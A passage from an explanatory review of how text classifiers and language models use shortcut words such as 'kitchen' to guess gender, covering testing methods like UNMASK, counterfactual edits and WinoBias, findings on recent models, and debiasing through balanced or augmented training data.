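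### Screening and editing in UNMASK

UNMASK, which has a language model propose suspicious patterns, then tests whether a trained classifier uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava begin with a screen that needs no new text. For each pattern, they take the training examples that contain it but whose true label differs from the label the pattern predicts. They then check whether the classifier outputs the label the pattern predicts more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent.

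In the invented corpus, 60 of the 5,000 sentences about men contained "kitchen". Suppose a classifier outputs "woman" for 9 of those 60, or 15%, and for 247 of the other 4,940, or 5%. The z-score for the difference is 3.5, above the 2.3 required by a one-sided test at the 1% level, so "kitchen" passes the screen.

This result is still a correlation, because the two groups contain different sentences. Sentences about men in kitchens might mention wives and children more often, and those words could be causing the errors. The screen was also lenient. All ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava had found for natural language inference passed it on both models they tested, as did all ten for toxic comments.

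The next step is a causal test, in which a language model rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. It is instructed not to simply substitute a synonym. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the rewritten example without seeing the intended label. If the labels disagree, the first model tries again with feedback. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. Some of the failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely".

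Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how each edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated label. They count a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten inference patterns. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with a similar design and more training, used six. Some of the results are below.

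| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean drop in BERT (points) | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Implied | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Open | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
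| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | No | No |

The difference between the two models is the most useful finding. Both learned from the same labelled examples, so nobody could have predicted the difference from statistics computed on those examples.

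Ravuru and Srivastava take the pattern with an odds ratio of 10 to show that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The principle is sound, but this result is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the pattern was rare and they obtained only 27 usable pairs. The average drop in BERT, 7.4 points, was nearly as large as the drop for negation, which passed the test easily with 421 pairs. They put the test's power at 0.34, so it would have missed a real effect of the observed size about two times in three. They would have needed about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the 1% level. The test therefore did not establish whether the models use this pattern.

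The drops may also overstate how much any one pattern contributes, because each edit removes all the suspect patterns in an example at once. On toxic comments, both models had counted as using all ten patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter version that removed one pattern at a time, BERT's reliance on interjections was no longer significant.

### The sentiment result

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to two collections of film reviews, where it proposed words such as "excellent", "brilliant", "stupid" and "terrible". Five patterns in one collection and eight in the other occurred often enough to test. BERT used none of them, by the same standard as before, and the average change in probability was well under one point.

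Ravuru and Srivastava present this as a success. Reviewers use sentiment words to express the label, so a test for shortcuts should not flag them, and this one didn't. But the edits allow another explanation. An editor who has to delete "excellent" and keep the review positive must put the praise into other words. A classifier that gives "excellent" a large weight will still output "positive" if it also recognises the new wording. The reviews in one collection average 231 words, so the unedited text probably contains plenty of further praise. The result shows that BERT could classify the reviews without these particular words, which doesn't establish Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that the model has learned to ignore them.

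The results on toxic comments make the success less convincing. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" are also target signal, yet removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, and they were counted as a shortcut. The same procedure did not count the other set of defining words as a shortcut. BERT may fail to recognise abuse that contains no insults, or the edited comments may have been milder.

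Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why an edit of this kind can't show on its own whether a classifier is wrong to use a word. The name "Spielberg" in a film review is irrelevant to the sentiment, so a sound classifier gives the same output when another name replaces it. Changing the word "not", however, often changes the correct label, so a classifier that ignored it would make mistakes. Checking that the output stays the same is therefore a good test for the director's name but not for "not". When a sentence contains a pronoun, "kitchen" is as irrelevant to gender as the director's name is to sentiment, which is why the crossed design works for it. Because these edits must preserve meaning, whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand which words affect the correct label.

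### How the measurements can mislead

Replacing "kitchen" with "car" also changes the sentence's length and how common its words are, and any edit can change a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers on 14.9% of them. It also changed its answers on 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, so the gender swap alone would have looked like evidence of bias.

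Their remedy is to give every input a second, harmless edit of about the same size, and to test whether the targeted edit changes the output more. When they re-analysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method still detected a clear gender effect on Bias in Bios.

Another problem with using a language model to rewrite texts is that it tends to tidy them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed this with a program that scores text quality. They took film reviews that began with a vowel, added typos, and had a language model rewrite each review to begin with a consonant, which also corrected the typos. In one example the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as though the opening vowel had been lowering the score. But it stayed at −5.6 when they had the new version rewritten to begin with a vowel again.

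Comparing the two rewrites, rather than either one with the original, removed the false effect. In the running example, this means rewriting a kitchen sentence as a garage sentence, rewriting that as a kitchen sentence, and comparing the two rewrites. The method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. It would fail if the language model changed "wiped" to "repaired" whenever it moved someone into a garage, and changed it back whenever it moved them back to a kitchen.

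Rewording a frame can change the test's result, even when the content stays the same. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded seven published templates for detecting gender bias in a sentiment classifier in 40 ways that kept the content. The verdict changed for 13 of the 40. Nine significant biases disappeared, three new ones appeared, and one reversed direction. In a test on natural language inference, changing the template from active to passive voice moved the measured gap between genders from −0.114 to 0.175. A test with a single frame would not reveal this variation, so the results should include the effect in each frame as well as the average.

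*Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) reports larger biases with templates than with natural sentences. It also offers a way to check the template itself, which is to delete the profession and see whether the model still prefers one pronoun. If it does, the rest of the template is biasing the model toward that gender. For example, a template with the verb "desired" produced more bias than one with "wanted".

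Conflict cases can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the stereotype. Joshi and colleagues tested a large version of RoBERTa on inference examples in which the two sentences shared most of their words but the first did not imply the second. It got 93.6% right on examples from an ordinary collection and 56.2% on examples from one built around tricky grammar. Both sets test the same shortcut, so much of the difference probably comes from the grammar. The crossed design avoids this problem by using the same frames for the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

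When the classifier is a language model answering a question, the wording of the question also affects the result. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that models chose "they" more often and "he" less often when prompts mentioned gender or gave explicit instructions. The shifts were larger when measured by counting the models' choices than by comparing probabilities, because a small change in probability can change which word a model chooses. A model that looks neutral in an obvious gender test may behave differently on ordinary text.

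The order of the answer options can also affect the results. *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests whether language models associate places with one gender, tried several variations of its prompt and found that reordering the options changed the results most. Asking in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this. If the log-odds of "woman" are 1.0 when that option comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, the average, 0.2, estimates the model's preference, and the order accounts for a shift of 0.8 in either direction. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) compares several such influences by measuring how well each predicts the model's pronoun. When the prompt contained an earlier pronoun for somebody else, that pronoun was a better predictor than the stereotype.

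Effects are hard to see in probabilities near 0 or 1. In Model A, exchanging "car" for "kitchen" changes the probability of "woman" by 1.5 points after "she" and 2.9 points after "he". Both changes fall below UNMASK's three-point threshold, so UNMASK would miss a word that changes the odds by a factor of 3.7. Counting changed answers is even cruder and would give Model A a perfect score. Log-odds show the effect, but they can also make a tiny change look large when a model is almost certain, so it helps to report both probabilities and log-odds.

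An average can hide effects that point in opposite directions. "Kitchen" might raise the log-odds of "woman" by 1 in frames about cleaning and lower them by 1 in frames about plumbing. The mean could then be zero even though the word affects every output. A large spread between frames or a large average absolute shift would reveal this. Yang and colleagues recommend calculating both an unsigned measure, for how much the output changes, and a signed one, for the direction. Effects can also cancel when averaged across words such as "kitchen" and "car", so Chen and colleagues reversed the sign for male-associated concepts.

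Finally, a tester who doesn't compare against a neutral word can mistake a model's general lean for a stereotype. Suppose "Someone was cleaning the kitchen" has log-odds of −0.5 for "woman", which looks like a link between kitchens and men. If the same sentence with the neutral word "hallway" has log-odds of −1.5, the model leans toward "man" in general, and "kitchen" pushes it toward "woman".

The control has to match the test sentence closely. Chen and colleagues replaced phrases such as "a cosmetics store" with generic ones such as "some store", and found that concepts with no gender association also shifted the log-odds slightly toward female words. This offset cancels when the average covers both female and male concepts, but it can make the effect of female concepts look larger and that of male concepts look smaller. Several specific neutral words, such as "hallway", "library" and "station",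 give a better baseline than a single vague phrase.

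## What the tests have found in language models

Researchers have tested language models for gender stereotypes using inputs that leave the answer open, which reveal a model's associations. They have also used inputs in which a pronoun or the grammar determines the answer, which show whether those associations cause errors.

### When the text leaves gender open

Someone who shops at a cosmetics store is more likely to be a woman, so "female" may be a reasonable guess. Chen and colleagues tested whether models make the same guess when the person has almost nothing to do with the store.

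Semantic leakage occurs when a word in the prompt pulls a model's output toward related meanings although it has no logical bearing on the question. Given "He likes yellow. He works as", a model may continue with "school bus driver". One explanation is that the model is building a profile of the person. Researchers tested this by comparing prompts such as "Michael likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" with prompts in which Henry likes koalas and the question is still about Michael. They counted how often the output was closer in meaning to "koalas" than the output for the same question without the opening sentence. Chance would be 50%. All nine models scored above 50% even when Henry was the one who liked koalas, and four of them leaked more in that case, so the koalas can affect the answer without the model profiling Michael.

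The gender experiment used 124 concepts stereotypically associated with women, such as knitting, nurses and nail salons, or with men, such as hunting, soldiers and hardware stores. In direct sentences, the person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In indirect sentences, the person only encounters it, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" or "Someone got a spam email about knitting". The researchers asked for the person's likely gender and compared the answers with those for a control sentence.

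Indirect mentions of female-associated concepts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the shift toward the stereotype was 73% as large as in the direct sentences. These figures cover Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions each of four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. "8B" means eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

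For the four models without instruction training, Chen and colleagues also measured the log-odds of a female word coming next. The average shift toward the stereotyped gender was 0.81 for direct sentences and 0.66 for indirect ones. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds. The shift for indirect sentences went in the expected direction for 119 of the 124 concepts.

Female concepts seemed to have a stronger effect than male ones, but much of the difference may come from the imperfect control phrases described earlier. In Mistral 7B, indirect mentions shifted the log-odds by 1.02 for female concepts and 0.55 for male ones. With gender-neutral concepts as the baseline, the effects were 0.79 and 0.78.

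Walking past a cosmetics store is weak evidence of a person's gender. Receiving an advertisement can also be weak evidence, because advertisers choose their audience, and someone who mentions a friend working as a nurse may be slightly more likely to be a woman. But shopping at a cosmetics store is much stronger evidence than passing one, and a model that weighed the evidence sensibly would show a much larger difference between the two than the one observed. The result therefore suggests that a word's presence is enough to shift the output. However, the prompts were very short, and none contained a target signal that could have outweighed the concept.

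In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested language models on sentences with no strongly gendered words apart from the pronoun. They had ChatGPT write sentences that make sense with either pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here". They discarded every sentence containing a word that occurred much more often with one gender in the Pile, a large public collection of text used to train language models. For each remaining sentence, they compared the probability a model gave to the "he" version and the "she" version. They counted the model as neutral on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

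The 28 models were neutral on only 9 to 41% of the sentences, and 22 favoured "he" in the example above. Making the word filter stricter hardly helped, changing the share of neutral results by at most 1.33 percentage points for sentences of up to five words. If a few gendered words had caused most of the preferences, removing the sentences that contained them should have made a much larger difference.

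A general lean toward "he" can't explain the results either, because the favoured gender depended on the kind of sentence. MPT 30B, an open model from 2023, favoured the female version of the short sentences more often than the male version, by 58 percentage points. On sentences about pairs of occupations, filtered in the same way, it favoured the male version more often, by 72 points.

These findings suggest that a handful of stereotyped words doesn't account for all of a model's gender preferences. They don't rule out context words as the cause, because the filter checked words one at a time. The ten weakly gendered domestic words in the earlier example would each pass the filter, even though together they raise the odds of "woman" well above the 1.65 limit. The models tested were Pythia, OPT, Llama 2, Mistral and others of the same period, with up to 70 billion parameters.

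Dates and places can also affect the choice of pronoun. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, gave models sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and "In Mali, ___ will be an adult". There are roughly as many teenage girls as boys in any year, so the date should make no difference. Yet the pronoun probabilities changed with the date and the place in models ranging from BERT to GPT-3.5, though the trends were weaker in the BART and UL2 families.

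McMilin attributes this to which people appear in the training text. If older texts mention few women, a model can learn a link between dates and gender that doesn't exist in the population. The link should matter mostly when nothing else in the sentence determines the pronoun. McMilin used this to build a detector for underspecified inputs. It inserts gender-neutral details and checks whether the model's choice of pronoun changes. On a set of difficult sentences about occupations, the detector's balanced accuracy was about 84% with RoBERTa and with one version of GPT-3.5.

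### When the grammar settles the answer

WinoBias, a test set from 2018, tests whether a model can tell which of two people a pronoun refers to. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", "him" is the housekeeper, since the carpenter did the helping. The target signal is the structure of the sentence. The possible shortcut is to match the pronoun to the occupation that stereotypically fits its gender, which would wrongly pick the carpenter. Replacing "him" with "her" makes the sentence pro-stereotypical, and the shortcut then gives the right answer.

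The usual measure is the gap between accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences and accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones. The gap is zero for a model that does not use the stereotype, even if it makes many mistakes, and 100 points for a model that uses only the stereotype, because it gets every pro-stereotypical sentence right and every anti-stereotypical one wrong. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so their grammar is equally difficult.

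Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, measured this gap in five open models. They then added the kinds of mistakes that learners of English make with articles, prepositions, verbs and spelling, putting the same mistakes in both sentences of each pair. They asked each question ten times, five with the two answer options in each order. The table compares clean text with text in which about 30% of the words contained errors.

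| Model | Pro-stereotypical accuracy, clean → errors | Anti-stereotypical accuracy, clean → errors | Gap, clean → errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 → 84.9 | 59.8 → 50.5 | 29.2 → 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.7 → 85.0 | 70.7 → 62.0 | 20.0 → 22.9 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7 → 90.1 | 78.7 → 67.9 | 16.0 → 22.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95.3 → 91.8 | 83.9 → 75.1 | 11.5 → 16.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96.7 → 90.9 | 90.0 → 78.7 | 6.7 → 12.2 |

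Every model did worse on the anti-stereotypical sentences than on the stereotypical ones, even when the text had no errors. This is direct evidence of a shortcut, since the grammar determines the answer in both versions. Errors in the text lowered accuracy on both kinds of sentence, but the loss was about 1.5 to 2.5 times as large on the anti-stereotypical ones.

The gap between the two accuracies widened, which means that the models often chose the stereotyped person when they failed to follow the grammar. If the errors had made some sentences unreadable and the models had guessed at random on those, both accuracies would have moved toward 50%, and the gap would have narrowed because accuracy on the pro-stereotypical sentences had further to fall. The figures for Qwen 2.5 32B match a case in which a fifth of the sentences became unreadable and the model picked the stereotyped person in two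 thirds of those.

The models' explanations sometimes mention the stereotype. Mistral correctly chose the housekeeper all ten times for the clean sentence above. After the errors turned it into "Trhe carpenter stopped the housekeeper and at help him", the model chose the carpenter eight times out of ten. One explanation was that "housekeeper" usually refers to a woman and "carpenter" to a man. When the same garbled sentence ended in "her", the model still chose the housekeeper every time, so the errors had not made the sentence impossible to understand.

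An error rate of 30% is higher than the 10 to 20% that Marcuzzi and colleagues give as typical of learners' writing. With errors in 10% of the words, the gap rose only to 30.7 points for Llama and 9.2 for the largest Qwen model. Preposition errors had the strongest effect, probably because a wrong preposition can change who did what to whom. The more a type of error impaired comprehension, the more it tended to increase the gap, with a correlation of 0.76. Errors in the instructions mostly made no difference, so the stereotype gained influence when the sentence itself became less clear. This resembles the earlier example of "the widower", where "kitchen" decided the label because the target signal was weak.

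*Is She Even Relevant?* reports an even larger contrast for a Dutch version of BERT, but in the model's activations instead of its answers. The researchers trained the model from scratch on 508 books, then trained a probe to distinguish female from male words by their activations. They applied the probe to the profession noun in sentences such as "De vrouw is een directeur" ("The woman is a director") and counted the result as correct if it matched the subject's gender. The probe was right for 82.5% of the pro-stereotypical sentences and 43.7% of the anti-stereotypical ones.

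Much of the probe's accuracy on women comes from the feminine forms of Dutch profession nouns. In anti-stereotypical sentences about women, the probe was right 83% of the time when the noun had a feminine ending and 9% of the time when it did not. The word "vrouw" therefore had little effect on how the model represented "directeur". But the woman's gender could still be available in the activations for "vrouw", and the study didn't test whether the model would later call her "he".

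### When other people's pronouns compete

Real texts often mention several people, which gives models another way to get a pronoun wrong. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can keep using the pronoun a text has already given someone. A typical item begins "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full". A later sentence about the accountant has a gap, which the model must fill with "his", "her", "their" or the newer gender-neutral "xyr". Between the two sentences, the researchers could place up to five about somebody else, such as a taxpayer who goes by "they".

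People filled the gap correctly 99.8% of the time. With no sentences in between, the best model scored about 95%. One sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five such sentences, Llama 2 70B was right only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. MosaicBERT, a far smaller model that reads the text on both sides of the gap, still scored 87%.

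To test whether stereotypes caused these errors, Gautam and colleagues compared each wrong pronoun with the other person's pronoun and with the one the model had chosen when it saw only the final sentence. They left out cases where those two pronouns were the same. For most models, the main error was repeating the other person's pronoun. Among models that generate text from left to right, as chatbots do, this error's share rose to nearly 85% as the researchers added sentences. BERT-large was an exception. With two or more sentences in between, it mostly went back to its original choice.

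Even those errors aren't all due to stereotypes. Every model tended to choose "he" when given only the final sentence, so a return to "he" may reflect that general preference rather than a stereotype about accountants. The first pronoun in the text is always the right answer, so a model could get full marks by copying it. This weakness in the test makes the poor scores more striking. None of the 37 models was newer than Llama 2.

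*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) repeated the experiment in German, where the noun and its article also show gender. A female vet is "die Tierärztin" and a male one "der Tierarzt", so the final sentence itself signals the person's gender. The seven models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 70B, almost always chose the matching pronoun when they saw that sentence alone. Adding sentences about other people still lowered their accuracy considerably, and between 57 and 95% of the errors repeated the other person's pronoun.

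Stereotypes seem to have played little part in the German results. Average accuracy was 66.5% for "er" ("he") and 63.2% for "sie" ("she"), which was not a statistically significant difference. Which occupations a model tended to assign to one gender also changed with the pronoun's grammatical form. If stable associations between occupations and gender had caused the errors, the same occupations should have been assigned to the same gender in every form. Some assignments also went against stereotype, with hairdressers assigned the masculine "ihn" and stockbrokers the feminine "sie".

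*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* questions whether the stereotypes found with isolated sentences matter much in longer texts. The researchers gave five open models sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair" and asked them to choose between "he" and "she". Nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender. The researchers then put another sentence about the same two people before it, which used a pronoun for the customer but not for the mechanic.

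Without the earlier sentence, the pronoun choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. Adding the customer's pronoun eliminated these correlations, except that Llama 3.1 8B kept a weaker one when the customer was a man. In most models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's, usually because the model repeated it. An unrelated sentence without pronouns generally had much less effect, so the extra text alone did not cause these changes.

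The researchers tested mathematically whether each model's answers could come from a fixed tendency that the customer's pronoun merely shifts in one direction. For 19 to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the answers could not, so simple repetition doesn't explain everything. A single correction for "the model's bias" would fail in many cases because the bias changes with the text.

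The correlations could have vanished even if the stereotypes still had the same effect on the log-odds. Suppose a stereotype moves the log-odds of "she" by 0.7 in either direction, and an earlier "her" adds 4. The probability of "she" then ranges from 96% to 99% across roles, compared with 33% to 67% without the "her". In a limited number of trials, many roles would get "she" every time, so the correlation could disappear. The study does show that a nearby pronoun can matter much more than a stereotype. WinoBias can't be used to test this because its sentences contain only one pronoun.

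Testing a gender classifier for both problems requires two kinds of conflict cases. "He wiped the kitchen counter" tests whether the classifier relies on the stereotype, while "The mechanic wiped his hands and called the customer about her car" tests whether it can tell which person each pronoun refers to. A classifier that does well on one kind may still fail the other.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

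Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers improves its performance on many tasks, so it might also make the model rely less on stereotypes. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* with four sets of multiple-choice questions about gender. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and an option such as "Cannot be determined". The last option was always correct because none of the questions gave enough information to choose between the other two. The researchers compared ordinary prompts with prompts that added "Let's think step by step".

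The effect of reasoning depended on the model and the questions. On BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 43 to 76% for Llama 3 8B and from 64 to 95% for Mistral 7B. Qwen 2.5 32B already scored almost 100% on BBQ, but reasoning lowered its score on StereoSet, another common test, from 78 to 69%. The score of QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, fell from 85 to 68% on questions about gender and economic status.

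When QwQ did choose between the two genders on StereoSet, reasoning raised its preference for the stereotype from 0.35 to 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearman and colleagues also classified more than 27,000 reasoning texts by the behaviour they contained, and found that coherent reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before correct ones. The behaviour associated with correct answers was noticing that the question lacked the necessary information.

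Most of the improvement from reasoning came from models declining to guess. A classifier that must output "woman" or "man" can't decline, so reasoning can help it less. Adding an "unknown" label would let it benefit, but only on texts that don't make the person's gender clear.

There is less evidence on whether reasoning helps when the input contains the answer, and it isn't encouraging. Marcuzzi and colleagues found gaps of 6.7 to 29.2 points on clean text even though they instructed their models to reason step by step. They didn't run the same test without reasoning, so the gaps might have been larger without it. When Gautam and colleagues asked chat models to reason about pronouns, adding sentences about other people reduced accuracy in the same way. Those were older models, but Mewes and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gautam in which newer reasoning models still did little better than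 chance on this task.

### Larger and newer models

The effect of model size depends on the test. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the WinoBias gap on clean text fell from 20.0 points with 7 billion parameters to 11.5 with 14 billion and 6.7 with 32 billion. But learner errors widened the gap by 2.9, 5.2 and 5.5 points respectively, so the larger models were no less sensitive to them. Gautam and colleagues found that larger models returned to their original choice of pronoun less often but were more likely to copy another person's. On underspecified inputs, size seems to matter little. Belem and colleagues found no consistent trend, and McMilin found that further training on instructions and human feedback affected gender's link with dates and places more than size did.

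Most of these models are well behind the leading ones. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. They used short phrases a child might have written, with spelling mistakes, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" and a matching phrase about a Superman action figure. They asked each model to imagine the writer and give a name, an age and a gender, and repeated every question ten times.

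Each answer's score measured its distance from the stereotype, with 0 for the stereotyped gender, 0.5 for a non-binary writer, and 1 for the opposite gender. A model that chose between girls and boys at random would average 0.5.

| Model | Average for feminine phrases | Average for masculine phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
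| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Bolzoni and Capraro focused on the difference between the two columns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 gave masculine phrases to girls more often than they gave feminine phrases to boys, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen did the opposite. Claude Sonnet's result was no longer significant without three control pairs that state the writer's gender, such as "I am a clever girl". The other five models did both about equally often.

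The overall level matters more for measuring stereotyped associations, and all twenty averages are below 0.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 treated the genders evenly, but followed the stereotype most of the time for both. The control pairs probably lower the averages a little, since a model only has to read the gender in those. These results show that recent models still associate dolls with girls and action figures with boys. They don't show that the models use these words as shortcuts for gender, because the experiment has no conflict cases, such as a boy who writes about his doll.

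Another experiment with the same ten models is closer to the mirror case, in which gender might wrongly affect the output. Bolzoni and Capraro asked the models to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They varied only the victim's gender. GPT-5.5 gave average ratings of 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 1.48 and 7.00, but rated torture at 7.00 for both. Llama 4 Scout answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time. GPT-5.5 had been among the most even-handed models with the children's phrases, so a good result on one test of gender bias is a poor guide to how a model will do on another.

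## Removing the shortcut through the data or the training

Developers who find that their classifier uses "kitchen" as a shortcut for gender can change the training data so that the word no longer predicts the label, or change the training objective so that relying on the word no longer lowers the loss. The methods differ mainly in what developers must know or have beforehand. Most require them to know the shortcut. One data method requires only a list of target words, and one training method requires no list but needs data from several sources.

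### Balancing the counts

The simplest remedy is to make each suspect word occur equally often with each label. In the invented corpus, "kitchen" occurred in 140 sentences about women and 60 about men. Developers can delete 80 of the sentences about women, or keep them all and count each sentence about men 140/60 ≈ 2.33 times in training. Either way, the first training update leaves the weight of "kitchen" unchanged, because the errors from the two labels cancel.

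Balancing needs no new text and works with any classifier, but it only corrects words on the list, so a word left off it, such as "apron", may stay skewed. It also does little about associations left over from a language model's pretraining. The labelled sentences no longer reinforce those associations, but if the classifier already gets the right answers from pronouns, it makes few errors that would lead training to lower the weight of "kitchen". Balanced data also may not be desirable when the skew reflects a real difference between women and men.

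Deleting examples can also discard most of a dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, into six groups according to the label and whether the hypothesis contained a negation such as "never". The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so deleting examples until the six groups were equal would leave about 9,100, or 4% of the data.

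Researchers usually compare such methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and feature where the model does worst. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that training on a balanced subset of MultiNLI raises worst-group accuracy from 65.9% with ordinary training to 68.9%. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut, the same method raises it from 46.9% to 85.6%. Balancing discards a similar share of both datasets, so how much it helps depends heavily on the task.

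### Swapping the target signal

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of the training examples. For a gender classifier, developers swap the target signal and the label in each copy and leave everything else unchanged. "She wiped the kitchen counter", labeled "woman", produces "He wiped the kitchen counter", labeled "man". The 140 kitchen sentences about women and 60 about men become 200 of each.

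The same happens to "car", "apron" and every other context word, alone or in combination, because each context now occurs equally often with both labels, so nobody has to list the suspect words. A partial-input baseline, which is given only the context, could reach at most 50% accuracy on such data.

In logistic regression, this removes the shortcut exactly. Suppose the best weights are a for "she", b for "he" and c for "kitchen". The weights −b, −a and −c fit the augmented data equally well, because they swap the loss on each sentence with the loss on its copy. The loss is convex, so the midpoint between the two solutions, where "kitchen" has zero weight, fits at least as well as either. A neural network may still use the shortcut, especially if it learned the association in pretraining, but using the word no longer helps it fit the labelled data.

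The swap has to change every genuine gender cue, including names. If the software leaves names unchanged, "Emma" occurs equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore a name that it should use.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed this problem in a simple linear model. If the edits change every legitimate feature, meaning every feature that belongs to the task, a model trained on the edited data ignores the spurious ones. But a legitimate feature that the edits leave unchanged cannot be distinguished from a spurious one. Under their assumptions, a model trained with incomplete edits does worse than one trained with no edits if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the legitimate signal.

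### Why edited data often helps less than hoped

Much of the evidence on edited data comes from natural language inference, where crowd workers change a sentence just enough to change its label. Joshi and He sorted these edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of a single type. When all the edits inserted words, the model correctly labeled 79.3% of test examples edited the same way, but only 67.8% of those in which workers had replaced words and 55.0% of those in which they had changed a negation. A model trained on 1,400 unedited examples scored 75.2% on the replaced-word examples and 69.3% on the negation examples.

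Mixing several types of edit improved performance on MultiNLI, which served as unfamiliar test data, but edited data beat the same amount of ordinary data only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. The benefit also depended on the model. Using edited instead of ordinary data raised BERT's score from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered the score of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

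The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Workers often created a contradiction by inserting a negation, so negation predicted contradiction better in the edited data than in the original. On MultiNLI examples that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data, compared with 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had reached a similar conclusion in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Adding edited examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of new ones, and sometimes made models less robust. They see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes a worker about as long as writing a new example, though they still recommend edits for testing.

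Results are better when the edits are more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that sentiment classifiers trained with machine-written edits, which could change more of a film review, did better on most unfamiliar test sets than those trained with crowd workers' minimal edits. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) found that sexism and hate speech classifiers had less unintended bias when trained with a diverse set of edits, only some of which targeted the concept itself.

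A gender swap avoids much of this trouble because developers can list most of the words that define the label, which nobody can do for contradiction. But the swap can still introduce new clues. For example, software might turn "She said they called her" into "He said they called his" instead of "He said they called him". This mistake appears only in copies with the label "man", so the bad grammar predicts the label.

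### Minimising the worst group's loss

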